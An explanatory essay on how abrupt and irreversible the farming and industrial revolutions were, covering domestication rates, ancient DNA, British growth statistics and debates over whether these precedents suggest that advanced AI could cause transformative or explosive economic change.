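# Historical precedents for abrupt, irreversible transformation of human civilisation, and what they suggest about advanced AI

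## What counts as an abrupt and irreversible transformation?

Human societies have several times changed how they live, produce or govern themselves so thoroughly that they never changed back. The two largest cases are the farming revolution, in which hunter-gatherers took up crops and livestock, and the Industrial Revolution, which began in eighteenth-century Britain and replaced hand production with machines. Historians add many smaller ones, such as the spread of electricity and the decline of serfdom in England after the Black Death.

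Some people cite these episodes as evidence that artificial intelligence (AI) could change the world suddenly and permanently. Others reply that most of the episodes took generations, and expect AI to change the world slowly too. As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, have solved several famous open problems in mathematics, and do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. They have not yet remade the economy. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (September 2026) says their economic effects have so far been disappointing beyond narrow applications such as coding.

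Some of the disagreement over what counts as an abrupt and irreversible transformation is about history, but much of it is about definitions. Two historians can agree on every date in the Industrial Revolution and still disagree about whether it was abrupt, because they are judging it on different timescales.

### Abrupt compared with what?

The simplest way to judge whether a transformation is abrupt is by how much changes within one human life. An essay from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, illustrates this with two invented people. Thomas Avery, born in rural Georgia in 1865, grows up with mule-drawn ploughs and cooking over an open fire; by his death in 1945 he has seen electrified homes, aeroplanes and the atomic bomb. Mary Gonzalez, who lives from 1945 to 2025, sees the internet arrive, but cars, air travel, wage labour and mass media are part of her life throughout.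 By this measure, only Avery lives through an abrupt transformation. But the result depends on whose life one picks. The same essay imagines an English labourer who is born in 1760 and dies in 1820, during the Industrial Revolution, still digging ditches and having only heard of steam engines.

Another test compares a change with the trend that preceded it. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of past technologies, extends the earlier trend and calculates how many years ahead of it an advance arrived. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and an invention now takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so the jump, or discontinuity, is 95 years. The result depends on the trend chosen. AI Impacts found eleven jumps of more than ten years in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships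 when it assumed steady linear or exponential growth, but none when it fitted a curve that steepens over time.

The growth in transistor counts was abrupt by one of these two tests but not by the other. Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* gives an average of 2,308 transistors per microprocessor in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021. That is a 25-million-fold rise well within one lifetime, but it was not abrupt relative to the trend, because it almost exactly matches the doubling every two years that engineers had been expecting for decades.

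Governments usually care about whether anyone has time to respond. The National Research Council's *Abrupt Climate Change* (2002) offers a definition for public use that reflects this concern, calling a change abrupt if it comes so quickly and unexpectedly that people or ecosystems have difficulty adapting. In medieval England, for example, the Black Death killed between 30% and 50% of the population. Parliament passed the Statute of Laborers in 1351 to freeze wages and imprison workers who tried to change jobs, but according to the R Street Institute, enforcement failed and wages rose.

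*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the same test to AI by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would then last 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been different and much riskier. The compression matters because technology can accelerate while human thought, elections and notice periods stay at their current speed. If everything sped up equally, including how fast people think and negotiate, it would make no difference.

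Slow change can also be dangerous. *More on disambiguating “discontinuity”*, a forum post on AI forecasting, points out that people may get used to gradual change and miss its importance, whereas a sudden jump at least works as an alarm, though perhaps one that goes off too late. The post also notes that if progress is smooth enough, AI systems that are only slightly less capable will already be around to help with the response. How fast institutions can respond therefore depends partly on how the change happens.

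### Three kinds of no return

No historical change can be literally reversed, so "irreversible" needs a practical meaning. *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013) proposes asking how long the effects last, what it would cost to undo them, and whether anything could substitute for what is lost. On this account, reversibility is a matter of degree. It can also depend on who would have to reverse the change, since one family may be able to take a step that eight billion people cannot.

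A transformation can become irreversible when people depend on it to survive. *Nutrition and Health in Human Evolution* estimates that about 4 million people were alive before farming, all of them fed by hunting and gathering. Only a few of the people alive today could return to living that way, even if everyone wanted to. Society has been becoming similarly dependent on electricity. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) argue in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* that trying to eliminate it now would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life.

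Some changes last because nobody chooses to reverse them, even though people could. The QWERTY keyboard dates from an 1878 patent, and many people consider its layout poor. A country could switch to another layout, but the trouble of retraining everyone has so far outweighed the gain. Such cases are examples of lock-in, a state in which an arrangement becomes extremely hard to change. They last because of people's preferences and the difficulty of getting everyone to switch at once, and either of those might change.

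Sometimes the earlier way of life has been destroyed, so that even people with the means and the desire to return to it could not. Foragers lost much of their land as farming societies expanded, and where a community dispersed, its skills and language could be lost too. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* draws a related distinction in environmental policy, between losing flexibility for the future and losing something different in kind from anything that might replace it. Compensation can partly repair a loss of flexibility, but it is much less clear what could compensate for the loss of a culture.

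A transformation can be irreversible even if its original cause does not persist. The National Research Council illustrates this with a ball resting in one of two cups on a tilting track. After a gentle push on the track, the ball rolls back to where it was, but a harder push sends it into the other cup, where it stays after the push ends. Physicists call this permanent effect of a temporary influence hysteresis. The Black Death looks like an example, since English serfdom did not recover after the epidemic passed.

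### How large a change?

A change can be fast and permanent without mattering much, so there has to be some measure of size as well. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone start from what they call practically irreversible change, which no motivated group could undo with the will, knowledge and resources it has. (By that strict test QWERTY probably fails, since a determined government could replace it, although they use it as an example of lock-in.) They then ask how broad the change is, meaning how many parts of life it touches, and how extreme, meaning how far it moves the basic measures of human welfare. This gives them three levels:

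| Level | What changes | Historical example | AI that might do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One domain, for good | Nuclear weapons and warfare | Mass surveillance, drone swarms |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life, with a general rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Language models, automated decision-making |
| Radically transformative | The measures of human progress themselves | The farming and industrial revolutions | Systems able to do most economically relevant tasks |

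The middle row covers general-purpose technologies, which people use and improve across most of the economy. The examples in the bottom row are revolutions rather than technologies. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone say there is no clear evidence that any single technology has produced a change of that size on its own, and they credit clusters of inventions. Elsewhere in the paper, though, they allow that plant domestication and steam power may have set off the two revolutions. They think AI might act like a whole cluster, since one underlying method yields language systems, machine vision and robots.

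Speed does not appear anywhere in the scheme. A radical transformation could take three thousand years and still be radical.

The same is true of the most widely used definition of transformative AI. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, defined it as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Because this leaves so much to judgment, Karnofsky added more concrete descriptions, any one of which is enough. AI might do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It might perform, at similar cost, the jobs that made up most of the world's full-time employment or wages in 2016. Or an AI-based technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, might be the main driver of the transition. A system could meet one of these descriptions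 while lacking many human abilities, so transformative AI need not be "artificial general intelligence", a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can.

Readers kept taking "transformative AI" to mean a smaller change than Open Philanthropy intended. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser attributes this to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" and responds by charting six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. The change after the first Industrial Revolution is far larger than the changes around the Black Death, either world war or the later "industrial revolutions".

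Economists have since tried to quantify the term. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* requires total factor productivity growth (output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain) of at least three to five times the historical average. *Transformative AI and scenario planning for AI x-risk* instead makes irreversibility part of the definition, which requires "significant, irreversible changes broad enough to impact all of society".

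If transformative AI means AI with effects like those of the Industrial Revolution, then "transformative AI will be like the Industrial Revolution" is true by definition and gives no evidence about whether such AI will exist. Advanced AI means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, including research. Because this definition covers only what the AI can do, whether advanced AI would be transformative is an open question, which the historical cases are meant to help answer.

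### Measuring growth

Most attempts to compare the cases rely on economic output. Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world produces in a year. *Population, Ecological Footprint and the Sustainable Development Goals* puts output per person in 2019 at about 16,000 dollars, at 2011 prices. With some 7.7 billion people, that makes GWP roughly 120 trillion dollars.

The growth rate is the percentage by which output rises in a year. Small percentages are hard to picture, so it often helps to convert them into a doubling time, the number of years a growing quantity takes to double. The rule of 70 estimates this by dividing 70 by the percentage rate. It works because the natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.69. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026), for instance, calculates that world output per person grew by 0.54% a year before the second industrial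 revolution of about 1870 to 1914, and by 1.20% a year after it. Those rates give doubling times of about 130 years and 58 years. The rule is less accurate at high rates. For growth of 30% a year it gives 2.3 years, when the true figure is 2.6.

Output per person is a poor guide to the deep past, because for most of history economies were Malthusian. When such an economy produced more food, more children survived, and the population grew until each person was back near subsistence. Anyone looking only at income per person could therefore miss the farming revolution almost entirely, since its gains went into supporting more people. This is why estimates of gross world product (GWP) before about 1800 rely on population.

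### What a precedent is good for

People arguing about AI may cite the farming and industrial revolutions for any of three purposes, and each needs different evidence.

The least demanding use of a precedent is to show that something can happen. Karnofsky wrote for Open Philanthropy that, with two such transformations in the last 10,000 years or so, it would be a mistake to dismiss another as unprecedented or impossible. One genuine case is enough to refute the claim that civilisation does not change that much, but not to estimate how likely a repeat is.

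Forecasters estimate a probability from precedents by counting how often similar events have occurred. They must first choose a reference class, the set of past cases to count from, and this choice can affect the estimate more than anything else. Two revolutions in 10,000 years make one every 5,000 years, or about a 2% chance per century on a naive count. But the economist Robert Ayres, whose list Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reproduce, counted five technological transformations beginning between 1770 and 1980, about one every fifty years. The hundredfold difference between these rates comes entirely from a prior judgment about which kind of event AI resembles. The estimate also depends on how the cases were gathered. AI Impacts looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, so it treats its count as a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur.

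The most ambitious use of precedent is to find a mechanism in the past and argue that it might operate again. The number of cases then matters less than whether the causes match. Karnofsky observed that new technologies and ideas, the products of human intelligence, seem to have driven both revolutions. If AI can supply that intelligence in bulk, people can manufacture the driver of such changes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* takes this approach, arguing that total research effort should surge once the cognitive work of AI systems is similar in size to that of people, because human research effort grows by less than 5% a year while AI cognitive work is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of people.

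In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts did not find the arguments of this type that it examined persuasive as reasons to think a large jump is more likely in AI than in technologies generally, where such jumps are very rare, though it called the question open. Even if a mechanism operates, later steps can limit its effect. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, summarise work by the economist Ben Jones on what would hold innovation back even if AI intelligence were unlimited: experiments take time, regulators have to approve the results, and people have to adopt them.

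## How sudden was the change from foraging to farming?

The change from foraging to farming took thousands of years where people first domesticated plants, but it could be much quicker where farmers arrived from elsewhere. In the 1930s, the archaeologist V. Gordon Childe called it the first revolution in the human economy, and it is still known as the Neolithic (New Stone Age) Revolution. Radiocarbon dates and ancient DNA, which Childe did not have, have since shown a more complicated history.

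### Slow beginnings

Fuller, Denham and colleagues (2014) distinguish three things that "farming" can mean in *Convergent evolution and parallelism in plant domestication*. Cultivation is people working the soil and tending the plants in it. Domestication is a change in the plants, which come to differ from their wild relatives. Agriculture is cultivation on such a scale that it becomes a population's main economic activity. They usually came in that order, often centuries or millennia apart.

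The best evidence on pace comes from how cereals drop their seeds. Ripe ears of wild wheat and barley shatter and scatter their grain. A few mutant plants retain it, which makes it harder for them to reproduce in the wild, but people bring home more of their grain and later sow some of it. Over many harvests, the non-shattering type replaces the other, and the crop can no longer spread without human help. The scar at the base of each grain shows which type it was, so archaeologists can count the two types at sites of different ages.

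In *Commensal domestication pathways amongst plants*, Fuller, Denham and colleagues (2025) compile such counts, along with measurements of grain size:

| Crop | Trait | Period of change | Length | Remains examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einkorn wheat, Near East | Non-shattering | 9725–6660 BC | about 3,100 years | 1,441 |
| Barley, Near East | Non-shattering | 9080–6200 BC | about 2,900 years | 7,854 |
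| Rice, China | Non-shattering | 5700–3500 BC | about 2,200 years | 26,269 |
| Rye, Europe | Grain breadth | First millennium BC | 500–1,000 years | 30–133 |
| Kodo millet, India | Grain breadth | 500–115 BC | about 400 years | 123 |

Rye and kodo millet began as weeds in fields of other crops, and people domesticated them thousands of years after the first cereals. By then farmers were experienced and could choose what to sow, whereas the first cultivators probably did not know they were changing their plants. Fuller and colleagues estimate that kodo millet evolved five or six times as fast as wheat, barley or rice. Rye may have evolved as fast, but that estimate is based on only 30 grains, and a longer series gives about twice the usual cereal rate.

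People ate cereals long before they farmed them. *When half is more than the whole* (2022) notes that wheat, barley and oats turn up in significant numbers at Ohalo II, a 23,000-year-old camp by the Sea of Galilee. Domesticated crops did not immediately produce farming societies either. In eastern North America people had domesticated several seed crops by 4,000 years ago, but according to Fuller and colleagues they began to prefer them to wild nuts only within the last 2,000 years. Mexican maize shows possible signs of domestication 8,700 years ago, but cobs large enough to support settled villages appear only about 3,700 years ago.

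The start dates are less certain than the table suggests. For rice in the lower Yangtze, *Multiple indicators of rice remains and the process of rice domestication* puts the start at around 10,000 years ago, more than two millennia earlier than the table does. It finds slow, uneven change until 6,500 years ago and faster change after that, as small paddy fields became common.

Some researchers doubt that domestication was slow. Hillman and Davies (1990), in *Measured domestication rates in wild wheats and barley*, estimated from harvesting experiments that people cutting wheat with sickles could have domesticated it within 200 years, and perhaps within 30. The rival "core area–one event" model holds that people in one part of the Near East domesticated their crops quickly and deliberately. *When half is more than the whole* warns that the shattering counts can mislead. For instance, wild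 cereals can go on growing as weeds in a fully domesticated field and make the harvest look half wild. Fuller and colleagues accept that this happened with rice, where the non-shattering share sometimes stops at 70%. For barley, though, genetic evidence now supports the slow account. *A haplotype-based evolutionary history of barley domestication* (2025) traces the crop's key genes to wild plants from several places and finds that a long period of cultivation followed. Even if the plants did change quickly, there were still long delays before people came to depend on them.

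### Fast arrivals

Farming came to most of Europe with migrants from Anatolia, in modern Turkey. They spread slowly. According to *Population genomics of post-glacial western Eurasia*, their ancestry appears in the Balkans about 8,700 years ago but in Denmark only about 5,900 years ago. When they arrived somewhere, though, they usually replaced most of the local population. Olalde, Altena and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion*, summarise earlier DNA studies as showing a 70–100% turnover in ancestry.

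Denmark is the best-documented case. *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* (Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues, 2024) is based on DNA from 100 skeletons spanning 7,300 years. Danish foragers changed little genetically for over 4,000 years, and farmers lived not far to the south for the last 1,000 of those years. Then ancestry, diet and landscape changed together. Chemical traces in the bones show that people switched from seafood to food from the land, and pollen from a lake on Zealand shows that they cleared the forest. Most of the early farmers had no detectable ancestry from the Danish foragers, and the rest had less than about 10%.

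Allentoft and colleagues call this transition "very abrupt", but radiocarbon dating cannot show whether it took ten years or a hundred. The earliest farmer in their sample, a woman found in a bog, can be dated only to within nearly 180 years. Some people of forager ancestry also remained for a while after the farmers arrived. One of them, a man buried at Dragsholm, had a farmer's diet, and others like him may have lived alongside the newcomers for decades or even centuries.

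Farmers did not replace foragers in the wetlands around the lower Rhine and Meuse. About half of people's ancestry there still came from foragers some 3,000 years after that had stopped being true in most of Europe. All 43 of the early and middle Neolithic men whom Olalde and colleagues tested had Y chromosomes typical of foragers, while 50 of 71 maternal lineages came from farmers. Forager communities most likely took in farming women. These communities grew some crops but kept hunting and fishing, in a landscape rich in wild food and poorly suited to early farming.

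Along the route into central Europe, farmers may have replaced foragers more by outnumbering them than by driving them out. Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, simulated the farmers' spread and compared the results with the genomes of 67 people. In the simulation that fit best, the farmers' effective population size, which measures how many people contribute to later generations, was about five times the foragers'. The two groups in that simulation had little direct competition and intermarried more over time.

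### More people, in worse health

Farmers became so numerous because they had more children. The anthropologist Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel inferred this from cemeteries, because where birth rates are high, children make up more of the population and therefore more of the dead. In Europe the share of immature skeletons rose by 20–30% over 500 to 700 years, according to Mongabay's *New evidence shows abrupt worldwide increase in birth rate during Neolithic period* (2006), and Bocquet-Appel and Stephan Naji used 60 prehistoric American cemeteries to argue that the increase was worldwide. *When the world's population took off* (2011) estimates the rise at about two extra births per woman. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* gives a far larger increase for the Levant, from 4.5 births per woman to 10, based on Bocquet-Appel's comparison of 200 cemeteries. Such estimates are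 shaky because small children's bones are often missing from cemeteries. But radiocarbon dates can be used to check them, since more people leave more datable remains, and *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* finds that the two methods agree.

*Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* describes Bocquet-Appel's theory that farming populations first grew by 1–2% a year, until death rates caught up with birth rates. Growth that fast must have been brief, since even 1% a year would multiply a population more than fiftyfold in 400 years. Estimated growth over longer periods is slower. Around the Baltic, *Climate induced human demographic and cultural change in northern Europe* uses 1,960 radiocarbon dates from 608 sites to estimate that the population grew 3.3-fold between 6,000 and 5,600 years ago, or about 0.3% a year. Summers warmed by 2°C over the same period,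 so farming may not explain all of this growth.

Population booms were often followed by declines. In the central Mediterranean, activity rose from about 8,100 years ago, peaked 600 years later and then declined for a millennium, according to *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, which draws on 5,263 dates from 1,330 sites. *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* finds the same sequence in most European regions, on top of a slow upward trend.

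Death rates rose partly because farming life was unhealthy. People lived close to their own waste, caught new diseases, weaned babies earlier and ate a narrower, starchier diet. They also depended on a few crops that could fail, and *Nutrition and Health in Human Evolution* describes famine as a permanent threat from the Neolithic onwards.

Some effects of the change show in skeletons. In *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (2022), Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues studied 167 prehistoric Europeans. After using DNA to allow for inherited differences in height, they found that the early farmers were nearly 4 cm shorter than the foragers before them. Christy Turner's 1979 survey of populations around the world found decay in about 2% of foragers' teeth and 9% of farmers'.

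However, skeletons can be a misleading guide to a population's health. Wood, Milner and colleagues pointed out in *The Osteological Paradox* (1992) that many diseases mark bone only if the patient survives for a while, so a cemetery full of damaged bones may hold the hardier people. A high birth rate also lowers the average age at death, even if the risk of dying at each age stays the same. Tooth decay is harder to explain in either of these ways.

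### Why did foragers take it up?

If farming made people shorter and sicker, it is odd that anyone chose it. In *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive than foraging* (2011), the economist Samuel Bowles found no support for the idea that the first farmers got more food for their effort, which makes the choice harder to explain. He estimated the calories that each way of life yielded per hour of work, including storing and processing food, and allowed for the wait until harvest and the risk of crop failure. The estimates are rough because they rely on data from recent foragers and hand-tool farmers in place of ancient ones.

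Weisdorf (2003), in *Stone Age Economics*, reports a common view among archaeologists that foragers knew how to grow plants long before they relied on them, so ignorance is also a poor explanation for the delay. In northern Germany, foragers living within 125 miles of farmers did not take up farming for 1,300 years. Weisdorf also cites a count of 38 competing theories of how farming emerged.

Many of these theories start from population pressure. Each extra forager draws on the same wild plants and animals, so returns fall as the population grows. Farmers with spare land can clear another plot and get about as much from it as from the last. *Spread of the cycles* explains that some farming therefore becomes worthwhile above a certain population density. But the cemeteries show that births surged after farming began, not before, and Weisdorf notes that critics of the theory see no sign of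 a food crisis beforehand.

The economists Gregory Dow and Clyde Reed avoid this difficulty by adding climate. In their account, foragers do not cultivate because they are bad at it, and without practice they do not improve. Mild weather after the last ice age allows the population to grow. During the Younger Dryas, a cold, dry period from about 13,000 to 11,600 years ago, people crowd into the few places that still have enough water. Foraging there yields so little that cultivation becomes worth trying, and with practice it improves enough for people to continue when the good weather returns. The crowding is local, so the total population need not rise first. The dates fit the Near East, where wheat begins to change just as the Younger Dryas ends. They do not explain why people in eastern North America domesticated their own crops many thousands of years later.

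Some theories need no outside pressure. The archaeologist Brian Hayden suggested that ambitious families grew delicacies for competitive feasts. In Weisdorf's own model, farming supports craftsmen and other specialists, whose goods make up for the lost leisure. Supporting them is a burden at first, so people put off farming for a long time and then adopt it in one large step. The Near Eastern cereals show no such step, though the long wait in eastern North America is a little closer to this pattern.

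No single theory covers every region, but Bowles's result suggests why farming could spread without making individuals better off. Groups that took it up had more children, and probably more fighters.

### From stored grain to states

Farming also changed politics, though its effect seems to have depended on the crop. In *The Origin of the State* (2022), the economists Mayshar, Moav and Pascali argue that cereals made taxation possible. Grain ripens all at once and has to last the year, so a tax collector knows when to come and can carry it away. Cassava can stay in the ground until someone wants to eat it and rots soon after harvest, which leaves much less to seize. An elite could therefore live off cereal farmers, and had a reason to protect them from robbers.

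Mayshar, Moav and Pascali compared societies around the world and found that complex hierarchies were more common where the land favoured cereals over roots and tubers. The overall productivity of the land made little difference, which is evidence against the older theory that fertile land produced a surplus that supported kings and priests.

### Was there a revolution at all?

The political scientist James Scott doubted that farming led naturally to states, because states appeared so late. In *Against the Grain* (2017), he dates the first small walled states in Mesopotamia to about 3100 BC, more than 4,000 years after settled life and domesticated crops began. In between, many people combined farming with herding, fishing and gathering, and had no obvious reason to specialise. David Graeber and David Wengrow go further in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), describing people who farmed casually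 for millennia, often on land that a river had just flooded, and who sometimes gave it up. The builders of Stonehenge, for example, seem to have kept livestock but abandoned cereals and returned to gathering hazelnuts. On this view, no society switched to agriculture at a definite point, so there was no revolution.

The domestication dates largely support critics of Childe's "revolution" on how farming began, but the critics are less convincing about what happened next. One community could drop its crops, but neighbours who kept theirs would in time outnumber it, and the foragers of Denmark had little choice. Childe's use of "revolution" is also more defensible than the critics allow. He borrowed the idea from the Industrial Revolution and looked for the same sign, an upturn in population growth, and cemetery evidence later showed roughly that.

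Whether the change was abrupt depends on how abruptness is defined. Nobody could have noticed the domestication of barley in one lifetime, since it took more than a hundred generations. Even the Baltic boom would have added only about a fifth to a village's population over sixty years. The arrival of farmers in Denmark may well have been visible within a lifetime, though the dates are too imprecise to prove it.

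The Baltic boom looks sudden compared with the earlier trend. The population had grown by about 1.9% per 25-year generation over the previous thousand years. At that rate, a 3.3-fold rise would have taken nearly 1,600 years, but it took 400. AI Impacts' method of measuring jumps puts the population almost 1,200 years ahead of trend, though hardly anyone alive at the time would have noticed the change.

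The inventors of farming had plenty of time to adapt. In a sense the Danish foragers did too, since they had a thousand years' notice that farmers existed, but they still left few descendants.

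## How sudden was the Industrial Revolution?

Childe took the Industrial Revolution as his model of a sudden change, but economic historians have since found that it was slow too, at least in its effect on average income. From about 1770, machines transformed a few British industries within decades, but output per person across the country rose by only about a quarter between 1760 and 1830. Over the next forty years, when the most famous inventions were already old, it rose by more than 60%.

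### The shrinking take-off

In 1960 the American economist Walt Rostow described industrialisation as a "take-off", in which growth jumps within a few decades. His main example was Britain in the late eighteenth century, and the statistics of the day seemed to fit. Walther Hoffmann's 1955 index of British industrial output turned upwards around 1770, the year James Hargreaves patented the spinning jenny, which let one worker spin many threads at once. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole found that income per person also began to rise quickly towards the end of the century. Charles Feinstein used their work to estimate that total output grew by 2.7% a year between 1801 and 1831.

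Both sets of figures had flaws. Hoffmann had no data for many industries and assumed that they grew at the average rate of the others. This in effect doubled the weight of cotton and iron, which grew faster than average, from about 6% each to 12% of the index. Knick Harley pointed this out in 1982 and estimated that industry had grown about a third more slowly than Hoffmann's index showed. Deane and Cole had to correct money incomes for changes in prices. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts writes in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (2019) that they used the wrong price index and so greatly overestimated growth in the early nineteenth century.

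Crafts and Harley's own estimate for 1801–1830, published in 1992, was 1.9% a year. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues then built a new annual series from the output of farms, industries and services, using sources such as farm accounts and the inventories of dead people's property. An early version of it lowered the figure again, to 1.7%, though it made growth in the late eighteenth century slightly faster than Crafts and Harley had. It gives these average rates of growth per year:

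| Period | Industrial output | Total output | Population | Output per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.49% | 0.63% | 0.32% | 0.31% |
| 1760–1780 | 1.00% | 0.81% | 0.62% | 0.19% |
| 1780–1801 | 2.18% | 1.54% | 0.97% | 0.56% |
| 1801–1830 | 2.59% | 1.69% | 1.43% | 0.25% |
| 1830–1870 | 3.01% | 2.40% | 1.18% | 1.22% |

Industrial growth sped up from 1780, but output per person did not grow quickly until after 1830. Until then, most of the extra output went into supporting a larger population, much as it had after the farming revolution. Thomas Malthus, writing in 1798, expected that to continue, but after 1830 output grew faster than population and continued to do so.

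The revisions lowered estimates of productivity growth even more than estimates of output growth. Crafts estimates that total factor productivity grew by 0.19% a year in 1801–1830, compared with an older estimate of 1.3%. *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts 2021), a later survey, describes the episode as a gradual acceleration with no take-off.

Historians disagree about when the acceleration began. In *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, Crafts and Mills (2016) find that trend growth in output per person was zero before the 1660s and then accelerated twice, once before the Industrial Revolution and once after it. If they are right, Britain's output per person was already growing a century before the spinning jenny. Other historians see only short spurts of growth before 1750 or even 1800, followed by long stagnation, and think British incomes were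 still no higher than those the richest parts of Italy and China had reached centuries earlier.

### Fast industries in a slow economy

Cotton output grew about 23-fold between 1770 and 1815, or roughly 7% a year. Cotton started with 6% of industrial output, so growth at that rate initially added only about 0.4 percentage points to the growth of industry as a whole. Because industry made up less than two-fifths of the British economy, cotton initially added less than 0.2 points to national growth. Its contribution increased as its share did. A sudden change in one industry can therefore appear in national figures as a slow acceleration over decades.

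Most of the economy still consisted of older kinds of work. Even in the 1840s, cotton, iron and steam engines together accounted for less than a quarter of British manufacturing, and trades such as milling, brewing, leather-working and wool brought in more. The number of working horses in England rose from about 780,000 in the 1750s to 1.25 million in the 1850s. Crafts estimates that steam power added only about 0.01 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth before 1830.

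Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson objected in 1992 that Crafts and Harley's calculations miss much of what changed. Small firms left few records, and historians had to guess at growth in trades such as pottery, glass and chemicals. Peter Temin added in 1997 that Britain exported a wide range of manufactured goods, which would be odd if only cotton and iron had improved. Crafts and Harley replied with a model of trade in which a country with a fast-growing population and limited farmland exports many kinds of manufactured goods anyway, to pay for food.

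Berg and Hudson's criticism of the method has some merit. Broadberry, for example, assumes that domestic and personal services grew in line with population, so the series cannot show any rise in these services' output per person. But errors could also overstate growth. Crafts warns that estimates of working hours are unreliable, and one alternative set would mean that output per hour fell between 1760 and 1800. The errors would have to be very large, and all in the same direction, to support the older view of a sudden take-off.

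Other measures do show a sharp break. The number of patents grew by 0.54% a year before 1757 and by 3.63% a year afterwards. Industry's share of the workforce rose from 34% in 1759 to 46% in 1851, a large shift in three or four generations. Gregory Clark, in *The Industrial Revolution*, calculates that the growth of economic efficiency in England rose from close to zero to close to 1% a year, apparently within fifty years of 1800, and calls this "the blink of an eye" in human history. Crafts could accept most of that, because a change that takes fifty years is fast compared with the millennia before it but slow for workers waiting for their wages to rise.

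### Is it a precedent for explosive growth?

Some people think advanced AI could cause explosive growth, meaning growth of gross world product above 30% a year. Critics often object that this is far outside historical experience, and a common reply is that the Industrial Revolution was too. In *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, the economist Matt Clancy (2026) examines that reply. Output per person in the UK grew by about 0.07% a year from 1252 to 1652 and by about 1.02% a year from 1850 to 1913. People who make this argument say that if growth could rise about fifteenfold once, nobody should rule out another tenfold rise.

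Clancy thinks this is misleading because growth in the old economy varied so much from year to year. A year of 0.7% growth was ten times the long-run average and still fairly ordinary. Ten times the average today would be somewhere around 20%, which is much rarer. So instead of dividing one growth rate by another, Clancy measures the acceleration in standard deviations, a standard deviation being the typical distance of a single year's growth from the average. Applying an equally large shift to today's economy gives:

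new growth rate = today's rate + (1.02 − 0.07) × (today's standard deviation ÷ the old standard deviation)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the old standard deviation of growth was 4 percentage points and today's is 2. The Industrial Revolution raised growth by 0.95 points, or about a quarter of the old standard deviation. A quarter of today's would be about half a point, which would raise growth from 2% to roughly 2.5%. Clancy's actual figures give about 2.8% a year for the richest economies, which would be a large improvement but far below 30%.

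Clancy is right to distrust the ratio, because it depends heavily on the starting rate, which was close to zero and is hard to estimate. Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, in *English Economic Growth*, put growth at 0.20% a year from 1270 to 1700, a period that includes the strong growth after 1650, which Clancy's baseline leaves out. The acceleration is fivefold from a starting rate of 0.20% but infinite from Crafts and Mills's trend of zero. The difference in percentage points stays between about 0.8 and 1.0. The same problem affects AI Impacts' method of counting years of earlier progress. Output per person rose by almost 90% between 1850 and 1913, which would have taken more than 900 years at Clancy's baseline rate but only about 320 at 0.20%.

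Annual variation is a doubtful replacement, though, because it doesn't show whether growth lasts, and lasting growth was what was new about the Industrial Revolution. Much of the variation came from good and bad harvests, epidemics and wars, whose effects tended to cancel out. In 1700, a forecast of 1% growth for the following year would not have surprised anyone, but a forecast of 1% a year on average for a century should have. It meant that people would end up 2.7 times as rich, whereas at 0.07% a year they would be only 7% richer.

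A better measure would be how much growth varied when averaged over about fifty years. Crafts and Mills find that before 1913 the economy kept returning to its trend, except for a few lasting shifts in the trend itself. Long averages therefore varied little, so the Industrial Revolution looks more unusual by this measure. Modern economies may not return to trend so reliably. At the end of 2018, British output per hour was only 2% above its 2007 peak, whereas on the earlier trend it would have been 22% above. If lasting shifts like this are more common now, a change as unusual as the Industrial Revolution would raise growth above Clancy's 2.8%, though it is hard to see how it could reach 20%.

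Using the old swings as a yardstick is also difficult because the Industrial Revolution helped to end them. Broadberry, in *British Economic Growth and Development*, argues that Britain pulled ahead of other countries mainly because its economy seldom shrank, and that its growth of 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870 was not particularly fast. Part of the rise in average growth came from having fewer bad years.

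None of these yardsticks takes causes into account. *Explosive growth from substitution* argues that growth took off because new technology let people produce more without using more land, which had always been the limit, and that AI could have a similar effect by replacing labour. If so, the size of medieval harvest swings has no bearing on how fast an economy could grow without its present limit. The essay acknowledges that current data show little about how close AI is to this. Clancy's test is still a good answer to people who cite the fifteenfold rise by itself. Someone who has a specific mechanism in mind can accept the test and still expect explosive growth, but their case then depends on that mechanism.

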